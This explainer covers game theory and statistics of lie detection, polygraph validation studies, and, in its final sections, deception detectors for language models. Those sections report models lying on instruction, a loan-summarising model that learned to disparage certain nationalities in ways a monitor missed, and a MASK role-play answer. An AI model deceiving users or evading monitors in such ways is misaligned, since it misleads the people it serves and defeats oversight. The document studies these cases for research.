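A detector that catches a quarter of lies does not improve the voters' decisions, because the politicians respond by lying more. If they lied as often as before, an unflagged "war is good" would raise the voters' probability that war is good to 0.57, and the voters would decide correctly three times in four. But the voters would still believe the politicians if they lied somewhat more often, so the politicians lie in two-thirds of the cases where war is bad. The detector catches a quarter of those lies, which leaves as many successful ones as before, and the voters again decide correctly two times in three.

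Politicians can keep this up until they lie every time war is bad, which happens when the detector catches half of lies. If μ is the receiver's initial probability that the favourable state holds and t is the probability at which it will act, the general limit is

q = 1 − μ(1 − t) ÷ [t(1 − μ)].

For the machine buyer, t is the trust threshold, 2/3. If it thinks the machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, its limit is also one half. Against a seller who can commit to a rate of lying, it should therefore pay nothing for a detector that catches only 40 per cent of lies. Min and Ederer also conclude that spending on detection makes sense only if it takes the receiver past the limit. If the rate of lying stayed fixed, a free detector would help the buyer or at least do no harm, by Good's theorem that free information never hurts a lone decision-maker.

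Past the limit, the voters do gain. With a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies, they decide correctly five times in six. The politicians now sometimes lie even when war is good, by calling it bad. The detector usually exposes this lie, and the voters then know that war is good. Because the detector sometimes misses such lies, an unflagged "war is bad" no longer proves that war is bad. In the model, the politicians mix their lies so that voters will support war after any message the detector doesn't flag. Ederer and Min (2022), in an earlier version of the paper, show that total lying rises with q throughout the range whenever t is at least one half.

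They point out that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose as fact-checkers gave him more attention. This fits the model, but one politician's record can't rule out other causes.

If the model has three or more possible states, the detector doesn't help the receiver, however good it is, because catching a lie no longer reveals the truth. Allowing vague messages has the same effect. If politicians may say "war is either good or bad", they can say that instead of "war is good", and no detector will ever flag it.

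### Why detection sometimes deters

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *Lie detection*, reach a more encouraging result by penalizing exposure. A suspect gives a judge either a precise statement or a vague one. The judge can convict, acquit or first pay to check the statement, and checks are more reliable on precise statements. A suspect gets 1 if acquitted and 0 if convicted, but loses a further π if the judge convicts him after a check contradicts his statement.

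Innocent suspects are precise. Guilty suspects sometimes imitate them and sometimes stay vague, and those who stay vague are convicted. The judge can learn from this choice only if π is large enough to keep guilty suspects from always telling a precise lie. If a check is right with probability r, a guilty suspect who is certain to be checked expects a payoff of (1 − r) − rπ from a precise lie. With r = 0.8, this is negative only if π is above 0.25.

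Once π passes that minimum, guilty suspects lie as much under a harsher penalty as before, because the judge checks less often. More reliable checks do reduce lying, and both the judge and innocent suspects gain. This gain comes entirely from deterrence, since the judge learns less from the checks than before.

Min and Ederer's politicians suffer no penalty for lying and can commit to a rate of lying. A passing stranger can hardly make such a commitment, although a firm or a politician with a long public record may come close. Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment holds only some of the time, and find that a slightly better detector can then leave the receiver worse off. If the commitment holds one time in three in the war example, the voters' success rate climbs from 67 per cent to nearly 75 as the detector improves from useless to catching just under a quarter of lies.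 Once the detector catches a quarter, the success rate drops back to 67 per cent, because the politicians can make "war is good" believable again, and it stays there until the detector catches half of lies.

### Finding out before the seller speaks

The agent might instead gather facts before it hears the claim. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies this when both the sender and the receiver see what the receiver has found out. It compares the receiver's best equilibria in games where the sender's message matters to the receiver only for what it reveals.

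Fact-finding never hurts her if there are only two states, such as sound and faulty. It also never hurts her if she has only two possible actions and the sender's payoff doesn't directly depend on which message is sent. But it can hurt her if there are three states and three actions.

In Whitmeyer's counterexample, the sender's type is low, medium or high. Think of him as a seller with goods of that quality, who wants an order and doesn't care about its size. The buyer's payoffs are:

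| Buyer's choice | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large order | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Small order | 13/24 | 13/24 | 1 |
| No order | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first, the chances of low, medium and high quality are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. High-quality sellers send one message and get a large order, while low-quality sellers send another and get a small one. Medium-quality sellers use both messages, and enough of them send the low-quality sellers' message to stop the buyer from refusing everyone who sends it. The buyer's expected payoff is 67/52, or about 1.288.

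Now suppose a public report comes out before the seller speaks, and is equally likely to be good or bad news. Good news changes the chances of low, medium and high quality to 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3, and raises the buyer's payoff to about 1.596. Bad news changes the chances to 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3. Low quality is then so likely that the buyer would refuse the low-quality sellers' message even if every medium-quality seller sent it too. Low-quality sellers therefore won't identify themselves, and some imitate the high-quality ones, so the buyer's payoff falls to about 0.962. Her payoff averages 1.279 across the two cases, slightly less than she would have had without the report.

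The example proves that fact-finding can do harm, but the loss is under 1 per cent, so it isn't evidence that the harm is often large. The cause also differs from that in the war example, where politicians use up the benefit of a detector by lying more. Here, the buyer's own discovery ends an arrangement in which sellers had been telling her something useful. Her findings do this only because the seller knows about them. Whitmeyer cites a result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman that information can't hurt a player if the other players don't know she has it.

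## An agent tests its own lie detector

An agent that wants to test a lie detector needs someone to lie to it, because it can't find out whether the detector catches lies by testing it only on true statements. The machine buyer didn't need lies, since it could profit just as much from a constant truth-teller as from a constant liar.

Suppose every seller tells the agent that his machine is sound, and 70 per cent of them are telling the truth. As before, a sound machine gains the agent 100 and a faulty one loses it 200, so an agent that believes every seller will earn an average of 10 per purchase. The agent also owns a lie detector that costs 10 per use. There is a 0.2 chance that the detector works, in which case its sensitivity (the share of lies it flags) and its specificity (the share of truths it passes) are both 0.9. Otherwise it is broken and passes 90 per cent of all statements, true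 or false, so its specificity is still 0.9 but its sensitivity is only 0.1.

The agent will make many purchases on the same day and must decide beforehand whether to use the detector for all of them or none. The sellers don't know about the detector, so unlike the politicians in Min and Ederer's model, they can't respond to it by lying more.

### The detector before any test

If the detector works, the agent should buy only when it passes the seller's claim, which brings in

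0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 47

per purchase. If the detector is broken, the agent should leave it in a drawer and earn 10.

Before any test, the agent doesn't know which of these it faces. The chance that a lie gets past the detector is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so using it brings in

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.74 × 200 − 10 = 8.6.

That is less than 10, so the untested detector stays in the drawer.

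More generally, if w is the probability that the detector works, using it is worth 48w − 1 per purchase. This passes 10 when w reaches 11/48, or about 0.23, and the agent's 0.2 falls just short. If the agent could find out for certain, it would use the detector when it worked and leave it alone otherwise, and expect

0.2 × 47 + 0.8 × 10 = 17.4.

Certainty about the detector is therefore worth 7.4 per purchase.

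### What one lie buys

Now the agent hires a volunteer to tell it one lie and runs the detector on her. Assume for the moment that her lie is as hard to catch as a seller's. A working detector flags it with probability 0.9 and a broken one with probability 0.1, so the chance of a flag is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the flag comes, the probability that the detector works rises to

0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 0.69,

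and using it is now worth 48 × 0.69 − 1, or about 32.2. If the lie passes, the probability falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.03, and the agent goes on without the detector. Before the test, it therefore expects

0.26 × 32.2 + 0.74 × 10 = 15.78

per purchase. One lie has delivered 5.78 of the 7.4 that certainty would be worth.

More lies give the agent most of the value it could still gain from testing. With ten lies, the agent should use the detector if it flags six or more. A working detector flags that many 99.8 per cent of the time and a broken one about once in 7,000 tests, so the expected value rises to 17.39.

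True statements don't help at all. A working detector passes a true statement with probability 0.9, and so does a broken one. After a pass, the probability that the detector works is

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2,

exactly where it began, and the same holds after a flag. A thousand true statements would leave the agent at 10 per purchase, with a bill for running the detector a thousand times.

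The kind of graph Skyrms uses to explain Good's theorem shows the difference. Here it plots the agent's payoff from its best policy against w. The curve is flat at 10 until w reaches 0.23, then climbs to 47. When the agent commissions a lie, the test result moves w from 0.2 to either 0.03 or 0.69. A straight line between those two points on the curve has a height of 15.78 at w = 0.2, and its distance above the curve there is the value of the test. A true statement leaves w at 0.2 whatever the result, so the test has no value.

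Known truths can't test the detector here because both hypotheses make the same prediction about them, but they can test some other instruments. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is either always right or a randomiser that gives a positive report with a fixed probability a, whatever the facts. For example, archaeologists can check a technique for dating artefacts on pieces that have dates chiselled into them. A reliable instrument always confirms a known truth, while a randomiser does so only sometimes. If a is 0.5 and the probability that the instrument is reliable starts at 0.2, two confirmed truths raise that probability to 0.5.

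But the more often the randomiser confirms statements, the weaker the evidence from a confirmed truth. If a is 0.9, as with a lie detector that lets nearly everything through, two confirmed truths raise the chance of reliability only from 0.2 to 0.24. One correctly rejected falsehood raises it to 0.71, and the agent would need 22 confirmed truths to match that.

### How much to pay

The value of a test grows with the number of purchases that depend on it. If N purchases are ahead, one lie is worth 5.78N to the agent, and running the detector on it costs 10. The most the agent should pay the liar is therefore

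5.78N − 10.

This is negative for a single purchase, so the agent shouldn't pay for the lie. It is 1.56 for two purchases and 568 for a hundred. If the fee is 5, the lie is worth paying for when there are at least three purchases.

| Lies in the test | Use the detector if it flags | Expected value per purchase | Most to pay the liar in total, for 100 purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 0 |
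| 1 | the lie | 15.78 | 568 |
| 2 | both | 15.91 | 571 |
| 3 | 2 or more | 16.95 | 665 |
| 5 | 3 or more | 17.26 | 676 |
| 10 | 6 or more | 17.39 | 639 |

The second lie adds very little, because if the detector flags one lie and passes the other, the agent is back at 0.2. After the fifth lie, running the detector on another costs more than the result is worth, even if the liar works for free.

If the purchases came one after another, the agent could try the detector on a seller instead of hiring a liar, since some sellers lie for free. A working detector flags 34 per cent of sellers' claims (most of the lies and a few of the truths) and a broken one flags 10 per cent, so a flag raises w to 0.46. The trial costs the agent only 1.4 on average, the difference between 10 and 8.6. But it adds just 1.64 to the value of each later purchase, compared with 5.78 for a commissioned lie, because most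 sellers tell the truth and the agent learns little about the detector from their statements. With 100 purchases ahead, one trial on a seller gains the agent about 160, and one lie at a fee of 5 gains it 563. The agent would learn more from trials on many sellers, and if liars charged enough, it would rely on sellers instead.

The agent could also test the detector with its own lies. This might work if the detector responds to any false sentence, but probably not if it responds to signs that a speaker is trying to fool a listener, because the agent can't fool itself about a sentence it has just made up.

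### "Consistently and on demand"

The commenter who raised the objection wanted someone to lie "consistently and on demand", and the test depends on both. Suppose the agent pays for a lie and the volunteer tells the truth instead, perhaps because it takes less effort. The detector flags her with probability 0.1 whether it works or not, so a flag is no evidence that it works. The agent, believing she lied, takes a flag as evidence and starts using the detector. With this test, its expected return is 9.86 per purchase, slightly less than with no test.

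Ten such statements mislead the agent more. The most likely result is one flag and nine passes. If the agent thinks it has heard ten lies, it will conclude that the odds against a working detector are about 172 million to one, when they are still four to one. A volunteer who sells lie detectors herself, and so wants this one scrapped, would have a reason to do this.

An agent can allow for the possibility that the volunteer will tell the truth throughout, but the test is then worth less to it. If it thinks the chance of this is one half, ten statements raise its expected value only to 13.69. Further statements, however many, won't raise it much more, because a run of passes could always mean either that the detector is broken or that she is honest.

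The remedy is an answer key, an independent record of which test statements were lies. The agent can write one only if it can check the facts. It can't check whether the volunteer grew up with a pet goat, but it can hand her a playing card and tell her to deny having it.

Even then, the record must include what she believes as well as what is true. If she misread the card, her denial may be an honest mistake. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem in language models, whose beliefs are much harder to establish than a volunteer's. It gives evidence that a prompt meant to make a model lie can sometimes change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

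The test should usually include truths as well. They were useless above only because the agent was already sure of the detector's specificity. Suppose a broken detector might instead flag 90 per cent of all statements, true or false. It would catch nine lies in ten, as a working detector does, so the agent could discover the fault only by testing it on truths.

The agent should flip a coin to decide which statements will be lies. If the volunteer chooses, the lies may differ from the truths in some other way, and the detector could respond to that difference instead of to lying. Kanwisher, in *The Use of fMRI in Lie Detection*, finds this kind of flaw in a brain-scanning experiment from 2005. Volunteers held two playing cards, and had to admit to one and deny the other while viewing a series of cards in a scanner. The card they admitted to was the only one that required a "yes", and it came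 up in 24 of 432 trials. Kanwisher thinks that the volunteers were in effect watching for a rare card, and that the scanner detected when they spotted it.

Once a coin fixes the share of lies, the answer key seems to add little. Suppose the volunteer makes one statement, lying if the coin lands heads, and the agent never learns how it landed. A working detector flags her statement half the time and a broken one flags it a tenth of the time, so a flag is still evidence that the detector works. The agent expects 12.82 per purchase without the key and 12.89 with it. But this comparison assumes that the volunteer obeys the coin and that the detector can have only this one fault. A device that flagged half of all statements at random would match a working detector's overall rate, and the agent would need the key to tell the two apart.

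An agent without a key might think of checking its detector against another one, on sellers' statements whose truth it doesn't know. Bovens and Hartmann show that agreement between two doubtful instruments can count against both. In their model, let f be the probability that a statement is true and s the probability that the second instrument is reliable. When both instruments report that the statement is true, this raises confidence in the first only if

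a(f − a)(1 − s) + (1 − a)fs > 0.

With f = 0.7, as for the sellers, a = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the left side is −0.09 + 0.035 = −0.055, which is negative. If both detectors pass a seller's claim, the agent's confidence in its own detector drops from 0.20 to 0.19, because two broken detectors are more likely than two good ones to both pass the claim.

### Who is deceived?

If an agent pays someone to tell it test lies, the payment is a counterexample to the loose reading of the claim, however the agent arranges the test. It is also a counterexample to the strict reading if it gives someone a reason to deceive the agent at its expense, which depends on who holds the answer key and how the agent pays.

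**The agent knows which statements are lies.** It tosses the coin, hands the volunteer her line and runs the detector while she says it. The lies give nobody a false belief, and the volunteer would gain nothing by creating one because her fee is flat. The agent has paid for falsehoods and benefited, which refutes the loose reading but not the strict one.

**The key stays sealed until scoring.** The agent has a good reason to arrange this. If the detector's output needs interpretation, an operator who knows which statements are lies may see in it what they expect to see. So an assistant keeps the record, and the agent hears the statements without knowing which are which. It might now come to believe some of the lies, but an ideal agent won't believe them very firmly. It knows that half the statements are false, and when its doubtful detector passes one, the probability that the statement is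 true rises only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.74) = 0.55.

If that counts as a false belief, it lasts until the assistant opens the envelope, and the agent bases no decision on it. With a flat fee, the volunteer has no stake in whether the agent believes her. This case is also consistent with the strict reading.

**The agent pays the liar a bonus for each lie that gets past the detector.** A flat fee buys false sentences but not much effort, and careless lies may be a poor test. Suppose a broken detector catches 90 per cent of careless lies but only 10 per cent of careful ones, while a working detector catches 90 per cent of both. If sellers lie carefully, a careless lie in the test is as useless as a true statement, because both kinds of detector would probably catch it.

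Say that lying carefully costs the volunteer 3.2 in effort and that she shares the agent's estimate of the detector. Careless lies pass 10 per cent of the time and careful ones 74 per cent, so a bonus b makes the effort worthwhile if

0.74b − 3.2 ≥ 0.10b,

which means a bonus of at least 5. At 5 she only breaks even on the effort, so the agent should pay a penny more. A careful lie then costs it about 3.70 in expected bonus and 10 for the detector, and is worth 5.78 per purchase. Over 100 purchases it gains about 564.

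This volunteer has a reason to deceive, because the agent pays her when its instrument reports that her lie is true. Both halves of the strict reading appear to apply, yet an ideal agent would sign the contract. The bonus also makes the answer key more important. A truth takes no effort and passes 90 per cent of the time, so a volunteer who passed off a truth as a lie could expect to make 4.50, compared with 0.50 for lying as agreed.

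Whether the agent gains from a successful lie depends on its starting w. If it would not have used the detector without a test, a lie that passes only loses it money. The agent pays the volunteer's bonus, concludes that the detector is probably broken and doesn't use it, as it would have done anyway. All its profit then comes from the lies that fail. With w at 0.3, however, the agent would have used the detector without a test and expected 13.4. A lie that gets through lowers w to 0.05 and persuades the agent to stop using the detector, which saves it about 8.8 on every purchase.

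### "Simply doing what you are told"

A defender of the claim can reply that none of this is deception. Kanwisher takes that view of laboratory experiments on lying. She argues that giving a false answer on instruction is "simply doing what you are told", not lying or deceiving anyone, and suggests calling the result an "instructed falsehood". The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* reports that many researchers have the same worry about such experiments.

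One definition of lying supports this reply. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie must violate the hearer's right to judge freely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who expressly consents to hear untruths gives up that right on the matter in question. An agent that commissions lies has given this consent, so by Grotius's definition it is not being lied to.

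The volunteer might also not be lying under Thomas Carson's definition. It requires the speaker to warrant the truth of what she says, or offer a sort of guarantee, rather than intend to deceive. His example is a negotiation between two hardened cynics who routinely misstate their limits and expect each other to do so. When one of them says "that is the highest I can go", he doesn't warrant that it's true, so he isn't lying. A volunteer whose employer has told her to lie half the time is in much the same position.

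These arguments settle less than they seem to, because they are about the word "lie" and the strict reading is about deception. The cynical negotiator may not be lying, but an opponent who believes him and pays too much still loses money.

Kanwisher's description also fits the flat fee better than the bonus. In two of the experiments she discusses, volunteers were told to answer falsely, but they could also win money. In one, they would get $50 if an investigator couldn't tell from the scans when they were lying, and in the other, they could keep $20 if they hid which card they were lying about. In the card experiment, one researcher told them to lie, and then a colleague who ran the scanner told them to answer truthfully. An instruction to lie explains a volunteer's false "no" but not her effort to make it convincing.

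Smith and colleagues distinguish a deceptive habit from deception chosen for its effect on another mind. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play may have no idea what its owner thinks. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a view of what the opponent will believe, and would act differently if that view changed. A volunteer on a flat fee can recite her line without thinking about the listener, but the bonus makes her consider what the listener will believe, as the poker player does.

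A narrower defence is that the volunteer fools only a machine. On the traditional definition, you can't lie to a robot. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that you can lie to people through a machine, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash dispenser. When a lie passes the detector, the agent reads the verdict and becomes slightly more inclined to believe the lie. The volunteer has therefore deceived the agent, though only a little and with its permission.

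The defender can still appeal to the phrase "at your expense" and say that the bonus is a wage. The agent chose the amount, can lose no more than about 5 on each lie, and gets a measurement in return. When a seller lies about a machine, the agent loses 200 that it never agreed to risk on him, and gets a broken machine. This difference seems real, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they feel that the lie-detector example misses the point.

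The bonus could still cost more than its face value. A volunteer who sees which of her lies the detector flags may work out how to beat it, and then sell the trick to the sellers. Let x be the chance of this. If it happens, a working detector becomes as useless against sellers as a broken one. The test's value then drops from 5.78 per purchase to

5.78 − 8.64x.

Over 100 purchases, and after the cost of the test, the agent still comes out ahead unless x, the chance that the person it pays ruins its detector, is above about 0.65. It would therefore be right to pay even if that chance were one in two. In that case the deception would be at the agent's expense, although the agent would gain overall.

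### What remains of the rule

The defender's last option is to count a deception as being at the agent's expense only if it harms the agent more than the arrangement benefits it. Then no version of the test that an ideal agent would choose can break the rule, but neither can anything else it would choose. When the harm is greater than the benefit, the agent expects to do better by staying out, and an agent that maximises expected utility already stays out. Adding the rule to the definition of an ideal agent therefore wouldn't change any of its choices.

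The rule is also weaker than the principle it follows from. If careless lies were as informative as careful ones, the agent would profit under either a flat fee of 1 or the bonus contract, so the rule would allow either. An agent maximizing expected utility would choose the flat fee because it costs less. The rule could still be a useful reminder to consider what a liar could take, for a person who can't do the sums, but an ideal agent wouldn't need it.

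eva_'s own version of the claim is more interesting, because it covers only cases where the agent needs the truth from people who can profit by lying. The tests above are not like that. The agent needs nothing true from the volunteer, because the facts are in its own records. This version has some content, and it survives the lie-detector objection even with the bonus.

It also gives the right answer about a badly designed test. Suppose the agent can't check the volunteer's statements, so it asks her afterwards which ones were lies and pays the bonus for each one she names. The agent then depends on her for the truth. She will make true statements, call them lies and collect 4.50 for each, and the results will be the same whether or not the detector works. An ideal agent that foresees this refuses to run the test, since it would pay 14.50 per statement and learn nothing.

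But the agent refuses because this particular bargain is bad. It accepts when it buys a machine from a stranger who is 70 per cent likely to be honest, though there it also needs the truth from someone who can profit from lying.

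## How real tests of lie detectors obtain their lies

Researchers who test lie detectors on people pay for lies much as the agent did. They recruit volunteers, tell some of them to lie and often offer a bonus to anyone who gets away with it. They have done this for decades with the polygraph, which records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning.

### Staging a crime

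In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to a guilty or an innocent group. The guilty volunteers commit a mock crime, such as stealing an object the researchers planted, and both groups then deny it while connected to the polygraph. In *The Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Honts and Reavy ran such an experiment with 250 paid participants, and an experienced examiner scored the recordings blind. Random assignment serves the same purpose as the agent's coin toss. The researchers also know for certain who is lying, because they arranged the crime themselves.

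A strong reaction to "Did you take the ring?" is weak evidence of lying, because the question may alarm an innocent person too. The most widely used polygraph format, the comparison question test, therefore mixes such questions with comparison questions, which almost everyone will answer untruthfully or at least uneasily, such as a broad question about past dishonesty. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, explain that guilty subjects should react more strongly to the questions about the crime, and innocent subjects to the comparison questions.

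This format requires even innocent subjects to lie, or come close to it. In one version, the examiner asks for the lies directly, by telling subjects to answer the comparison questions falsely.

Many of the experiments also reward subjects for succeeding. Honts and colleagues sorted experiments by incentive, and in 57 of 83 sets of results, subjects could win something depending on the outcome of the test. Brain-imaging researchers made similar offers in two of the experiments that Kanwisher criticises.

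These offers resemble the agent's bonus for each lie that gets past its detector. They also divide the roles as the sealed answer key did, so a thief may fool the examiner but not the researchers who paid the thief.

### Scoring the detector

The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Suppose a detector gives every statement a score, with higher scores for more suspicious statements. If you draw one lie and one truth at random, the AUROC is the probability that the lie has the higher score, counting a tie as half:

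AUROC = P(lie scores higher) + ½ × P(tie).

Suppose three lies score 9, 7 and 4, and three truths score 6, 3 and 2. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine lie-truth pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The measure doesn't depend on where the tester draws the line between a flag and a pass. With the line at 5, this detector catches two of the three lies and passes two of the three truths. With the line at 3.5, it catches all three lies and still passes two truths. The curve in the name plots the share of lies caught against the share of truths wrongly flagged, for every possible line.

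The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calls this measure the "accuracy index". Its committee found 194 studies, but only 57 met minimal scientific standards and gave usable figures. All 57 concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The laboratory studies among them covered 3,099 examinations in 52 sets of subjects. Their median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.81 and 0.91.

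An AUROC of 0.86 doesn't mean that the polygraph is right 86 per cent of the time. Suppose the scores of liars and truth-tellers form two bell curves of equal width, and the tester picks the threshold that is equally accurate for both groups. The polygraph then classifies

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.86) ÷ √2) = 0.78

of each group correctly, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

How far to trust a flag also depends on what share of the people tested are lying. In a mock-crime experiment, the researcher sets this share, often at about half. An agency that screens its staff for spies may have 10 among 10,000 employees. A polygraph that classified 78 per cent of each group correctly would flag about 8 of the spies and 2,198 of the innocent employees, so about one flag in 280 would point to a spy. Researchers can use paid lies to measure how often a detector catches a lie, but not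 how common lies are where the detector will be used.

The results also varied widely between studies. Among those that wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of truthful subjects, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. Chance explains some of this, since the median data set had only 48 subjects, but the committee thought the differences were too large to be chance alone. It checked the studies' size, quality, funding and date, and found no pattern that explained the differences.

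One other polygraph format, the concealed information test, scored slightly better than comparison questions, with a median of 0.88 against 0.85, though the gap may be chance. In this test, the examiner looks for signs that a subject recognises details of the crime. The reaction is supposed to come from recognition, so the lie itself hardly matters, and the researchers are really paying for a person with guilty knowledge.

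### What a bonus adds

A volunteer who fails a mock-crime test loses a bonus at most, while a suspect who fails a test in a real investigation may go to prison. It isn't clear whether higher stakes make the test more or less accurate. The National Research Council's committee considered that they might make liars react more strongly and so be easier to catch. But fear of a false accusation might also make innocent people react like liars. Only one laboratory study in the committee's review had stakes that mattered to the subjects' lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

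Honts and colleagues had more data, with 138 sets of results from experiments and real cases. They measured accuracy by the correlation between subjects' guilt and the test's verdicts, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. They scored guilty subjects as −1 and innocent ones as 1, and verdicts of deceptive as −1, inconclusive as 0 and truthful as 1. The correlation was 0.69 overall, 0.61 where subjects had no incentive, 0.65 where they could win something and 0.76 where the test had real consequences. They therefore advise researchers to build a reward or punishment into their experiments.

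The evidence that the bonus itself affects polygraph results is weak. Among the experiments alone, the difference between those with an incentive and those without one could easily be chance. The trend depends on the real cases, which differ from experiments in other ways. In the agent's test, a bonus led to careful lies that were harder to catch. If a bonus has any effect on the polygraph, it seems to make lies easier to catch, perhaps because volunteers with something to lose are more nervous.

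### Lies that nobody ordered

Real suspects lie without being paid, and they have strong reasons to lie well. The National Research Council's committee found seven usable field studies, covering 582 tests, with a median AUROC of 0.89, about the same as in laboratory studies. In the field, researchers have to establish afterwards who was lying, and they usually rely on confessions.

Relying on confessions biases the sample, because the test result affects who confesses. The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass. Police press harder when a suspect fails, so 30 per cent of those who fail confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass. That makes 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. A researcher who studies only these 70 cases will find that the polygraph caught 86 per cent of the guilty, when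 it caught 67 per cent of all 300.

More generally, let s be the true share of guilty suspects who fail, and suppose that a suspect who fails is k times as likely to confess as one who passes. The share of confessed cases in which the suspect failed is then

ks ÷ (ks + 1 − s).

With s = 2/3 and k = 3, this gives the 86 per cent in the example. With the same k, a polygraph that failed guilty suspects at random half the time would appear to catch 75 per cent of them. If nobody who passed confessed, a polygraph that failed any guilty suspects would appear to catch all of them.

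The bias complicates the comparison between lies that researchers order and lies that suspects tell against the rules. Honts and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for experiments and 0.77 for field studies, which would suggest that forbidden lies are easier to detect. If guilty and innocent subjects are equally numerous, no result is inconclusive and the test is right about the same share p of each group, then the correlation is 2p − 1, so p is 0.82 in the experiments and 0.885 in the field.

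With s = 0.82 in the formula, a k of only 1.7 raises the apparent accuracy to 0.885. If the selection of innocent cases is equally biased, the whole gap could come from which cases researchers were able to confirm. Nobody knows the true k, but 1.7 is well below the 3 in the National Research Council's example.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, argue that research quality has changed little since the 2003 review and that the polygraph's error rate is still unknown. They use a thought experiment in which a test no better than chance appears highly accurate. Honts and colleagues object that a thought experiment is not evidence. They point to two field studies that determined guilt by a method based on pairs of tests instead of by confession. Their correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, compared with a mean of 0.71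 for the field studies as a group.

That is some evidence against a large confession bias, but two studies can't settle the matter, and critics dispute the method. Both sides agree that the field research is weak. Honts and colleagues call it disturbing how similar its methods are, although one of them works for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

Ideally, researchers would know for certain who was lying, as they do in the laboratory, and the stakes would be as high as in a real case. The National Research Council considered randomly assigning people to lie when a lot depends on the result, but thought the obstacles might be insurmountable. For instance, the people assigned to lie would be more likely to drop out, and those who stayed might be unusually confident liars.

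### Responding to the order

Kanwisher's complaint about instructed falsehoods also matters in practice. A volunteer who lies on instruction differs from a truthful one both in lying and in having been told to lie. A detector that responds only to the instruction will do very well in the laboratory but be useless against anyone who lies on their own initiative.

Being told to lie is hard to separate from lying itself in people, but easier in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Researchers can leave the order to lie in a conversation and replace the model's false answer with a true one. In 2023, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built an early detector from lies that the model GPT-3.5 told when instructed to. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, many of them unrelated to the lie, and a statistical formula converts the answers into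 a verdict.

The detector also worked on other models and on some lies that nobody had asked for, such as those of a model playing a salesman. This is evidence that it had learned more than the signs of an instruction to lie. But when the researchers swapped answers, its verdict matched the instruction each time.

| Was there an order to lie? | Answer in the conversation | Detector's usual verdict |
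|---|---|---|
| Yes | False | Lie |
| Yes | True, put in by the researchers | Lie |
| No | True | Truth |
| No | False, put in by the researchers | Truth |

The last row may not be a mistake, since the falsehood came from the researchers and the model had not lied. The second row is harder to defend. One of the researchers explained that the method detects whether the conversation so far has put the model in a "lying mood". A model told to lie will probably lie again, so the verdict is a reasonable prediction about later answers, but it is wrong about the current one.

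With people, a tester can offer a chance to gain by lying instead of ordering them to lie. In *Designing good deception*, Oey, Schachner and Vul had 193 students play a game in which one player draws ten marbles and reports how many are red. The second player sees only the report and can accept or challenge it. If the second player accepts a report of r red marbles, the first scores r and the second scores 10 − r. If the second player challenges a lie, the second gains r and the first loses r. If the second player challenges a true report, the first gains r and the second loses r.

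Suppose you draw two red marbles. If you report two and your opponent accepts it, you finish the round 6 points behind him. If you claim six, you finish 2 points ahead if he accepts it and 12 behind if he challenges it. Assuming he would never challenge an honest two, the lie is worth telling unless he challenges a claim of six more than 57 per cent of the time. The students seemed to weigh the risks roughly this way. They tended to exaggerate low draws and reported draws above five more or less honestly.

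The students chose which rounds to lie in, and the computer recorded every draw, so there is no doubt about which statements were lies. But the lies cluster in rounds with a poor draw, so a detector tested on them might be responding to disappointment rather than to lying. The rules of the game also allowed lying, so the students had no reason to feel guilty about it.

### Cheap lies and doubtful answer keys

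Researchers can get plenty of false statements from a language model for almost no money, but labeling them is hard. The labels have to record what the model believed and, for some purposes, what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues want detectors for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so they can't check whether a detector would catch it.

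One obstacle is that a misleading answer may be a reflex. Researchers can train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, but such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications is harder to judge. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It came to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of being harsh about some nationalities.

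Role-play is another obstacle. MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests, includes a scene in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after a possible breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were and described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a thriller. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, but the model may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist does, without lying to the reader.

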